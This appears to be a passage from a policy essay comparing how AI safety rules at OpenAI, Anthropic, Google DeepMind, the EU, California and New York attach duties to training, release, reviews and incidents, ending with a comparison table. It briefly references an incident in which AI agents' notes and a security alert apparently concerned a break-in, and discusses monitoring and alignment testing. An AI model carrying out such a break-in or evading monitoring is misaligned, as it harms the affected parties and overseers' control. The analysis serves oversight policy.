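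The disadvantage of waiting would depend on other countries. If each wait delayed the next American model by its full length and Chinese developers did not slow down, the third or fourth wait would eliminate the American lead of about seven months. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models.

David Sacks, the White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that companies would shape regulation to suit themselves. The criticism fits some of the proposals better than others. Evaluators and risk assessments burden a new competitor more than a company of Anthropic's size, though lawmakers could exempt small developers, as California does. The wait would fall first on whoever has the strongest model, so it would be an odd request from a leading company that only wanted to hold back its rivals. The wait could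 still protect the leaders from one another. Sacks had also defended the export-control order against Fable 5, which gave the government a similar power over one company without any of the written rules that Amodei wants.

OpenAI has accepted much of the same agenda. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for consistent reporting rules and for public institutions that can test models before release. It also proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, businesses that build on them and ordinary users each to secure the systems they control, a duty that would continue after release. OpenAI promised to make proposals on the pace of development later.

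### Is release easier to enforce?

Release is public, so outsiders can more easily check whether a developer has met the duties attached to it. If a developer started selling a new frontier model in California without publishing the required report, a journalist could establish the violation the same day. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its staff pause a suspicious training run when they cannot explain an alert within 30 minutes.

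Lapses are also easier to measure when a duty has a fixed deadline. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had completed a round of tests three days after its own three-month limit. It could measure the lapse exactly because the rule contained a number, which would not have been possible with a rule to keep risk "acceptable". Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months, which it said would avoid rushed tests. A company could not change a deadline set by law in this way.

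Incident reporting is harder to enforce because the deadline usually depends on when the developer discovers the problem. In the Hugging Face case, a 15-day limit could have expired in mid-June, mid-July or early August, depending on whether OpenAI's discovery occurred when staff first saw the agents' notes, when the security tool raised its alert or when the company made the connection. A regulator would need the company's internal messages to decide which date applied. California's definition of a critical incident is also narrow and may not cover the break-in.

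The date of release can also be unclear. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 50 organisations but said it did not plan to make the model generally available. California avoids most of this problem by counting a model as deployed once any third party can use it, unless the access is mainly for developing or testing the model. Deciding when an update becomes a "substantially modified" version is harder. OpenAI thought its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was too subtle to announce.

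Outsiders can easily check whether a document required by a release rule exists, but not whether it is right. For example, X filed its risk reports in the EU for three years without assessing Grok. To judge the quality of a safety report, an inspector needs access to the model, the test results and the staff, which is much the same access needed to check a continuing duty.

Some outsiders are beginning to get that access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement has rules for talking to employees, declaring conflicts of interest, settling disputes and publishing results. Assessors with this access could compare alert times with staff response times, so even the 30-minute rule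 would be fairly easy to check. However, OpenAI takes part by choice, and a regulator could rely on the access only if a law guaranteed it.

None of the laws compared here requires an official's approval before a release. They use release as a convenient date for paperwork and let the developer decide whether to release. Regulators therefore lack most of the bargaining power that release can give them, the kind the FDA has over drug companies.

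### Reviews that never end in a refusal

A second objection to continuing duties is that periodic review lets a developer avoid saying no. Before a release, managers have to choose whether to go ahead. A scheduled review usually concerns a model that customers already use, and it can end with a list of improvements. Anthropic's policy allows the company to report that the risk from the whole industry is too high and explain why it is continuing anyway.

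Suppose a developer learned of harm only through such reviews, held every six months. A harm that began at a random time would go unnoticed for three months on average. With the invented figures used earlier (p = 0.1, h = 10, T = 24, c = 1, e = 0.8), the expected harm would be 8 units, and quarterly reviews would lower it to 6.8. But if the developer recorded the problem and changed nothing, e would be zero, and the expected harm would stay at 24 units however often it held reviews. Requiring the developer to act on what a review finds would therefore reduce expected harm far more than requiring more frequent reviews.

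The record of 2026 does not show that formal gates produce more refusals to release. OpenAI's framework explicitly required it to halt at the Critical level, yet OpenAI released its first Critical model 27 days after warning that Astra might be one. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to pause and removed all references to hacking, which the previous version had kept under assessment. Anthropic then held back two models without a rule that required it to. Six weeks after the policy change, it declined to put Mythos Preview on general sale because of the model's hacking abilities, and in August it had no plans to release the stronger Model 2.

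Anthropic gave up less through these refusals than it may appear. It still sold Mythos Preview to selected customers, and it described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions. Both refusals also concerned whether to release a model, which supports the view that companies find it easier to say no at that point. GPT-4o's rollback, Grok's restrictions and Fable 5's withdrawal all came after release, in response to user feedback, public complaints or an urgent warning rather than a scheduled review.

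The objection is therefore right about most current reviews, but a regulator could design a better one. Under OpenAI's legal framework, the company already has to record the foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. If it also had to name the consequence in advance, such as limiting the model to vetted customers, whoever carried out the next review would have to check whether those conditions had arisen and, if so, apply the consequence. This resembles O'Brien and colleagues' advice to decide beforehand which evidence triggers which correction. An outside reviewer would make it harder for the company to loosen the conditions once they had been met.

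### The rules by trigger

The table compares the adopted rules and leaves out Amodei's proposals. It lists only the main duties, so a lesser duty may still apply where the table shows a dash. "Safeguards" means those the developer judges sufficient, except where the Commission intervenes.

| Rule | Before or during training | Internal use | Release | Update | Fixed intervals | Incident | Recall |
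|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Halt at Critical until standards exist | Safeguards at Critical, and for large-scale use at High in hacking | Safeguards at High and Critical | Reassess after major changes in ability or access | – | Review safeguards that seem to fail | – |
| OpenAI's additions since August 2026 | Safety documents before a frontier run continues (a guideline) | Alignment test first, then monitoring, for models like Astra | Monitoring of customers' agents | – | – | – | – |
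| Anthropic's policy since version 3.0 | Free to pause, with no duty to | Risk Report if the model adds significant risk | Safeguards for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons | Risk updates between reports | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | – | – |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | – | Safety case for large-scale use of models that greatly speed up AI research | Safety case at critical levels | – | – | – | – |
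| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notify the Commission at the computing threshold | Continue only if risks are acceptable | Report to the AI Office | New report if the old one no longer holds | Report checked every 6 months, framework every year | Report within 2 to 15 days | Commission can require it |
| California's SB 53 | – | Risk summaries, normally every 3 months | Public report | Public report if substantially modified | Framework reviewed every year | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | – |
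| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | – | – | Public report | – | Framework reviewed every year | Report within 72 hours | – |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | – | – | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days beforehand | – | – | – | – |
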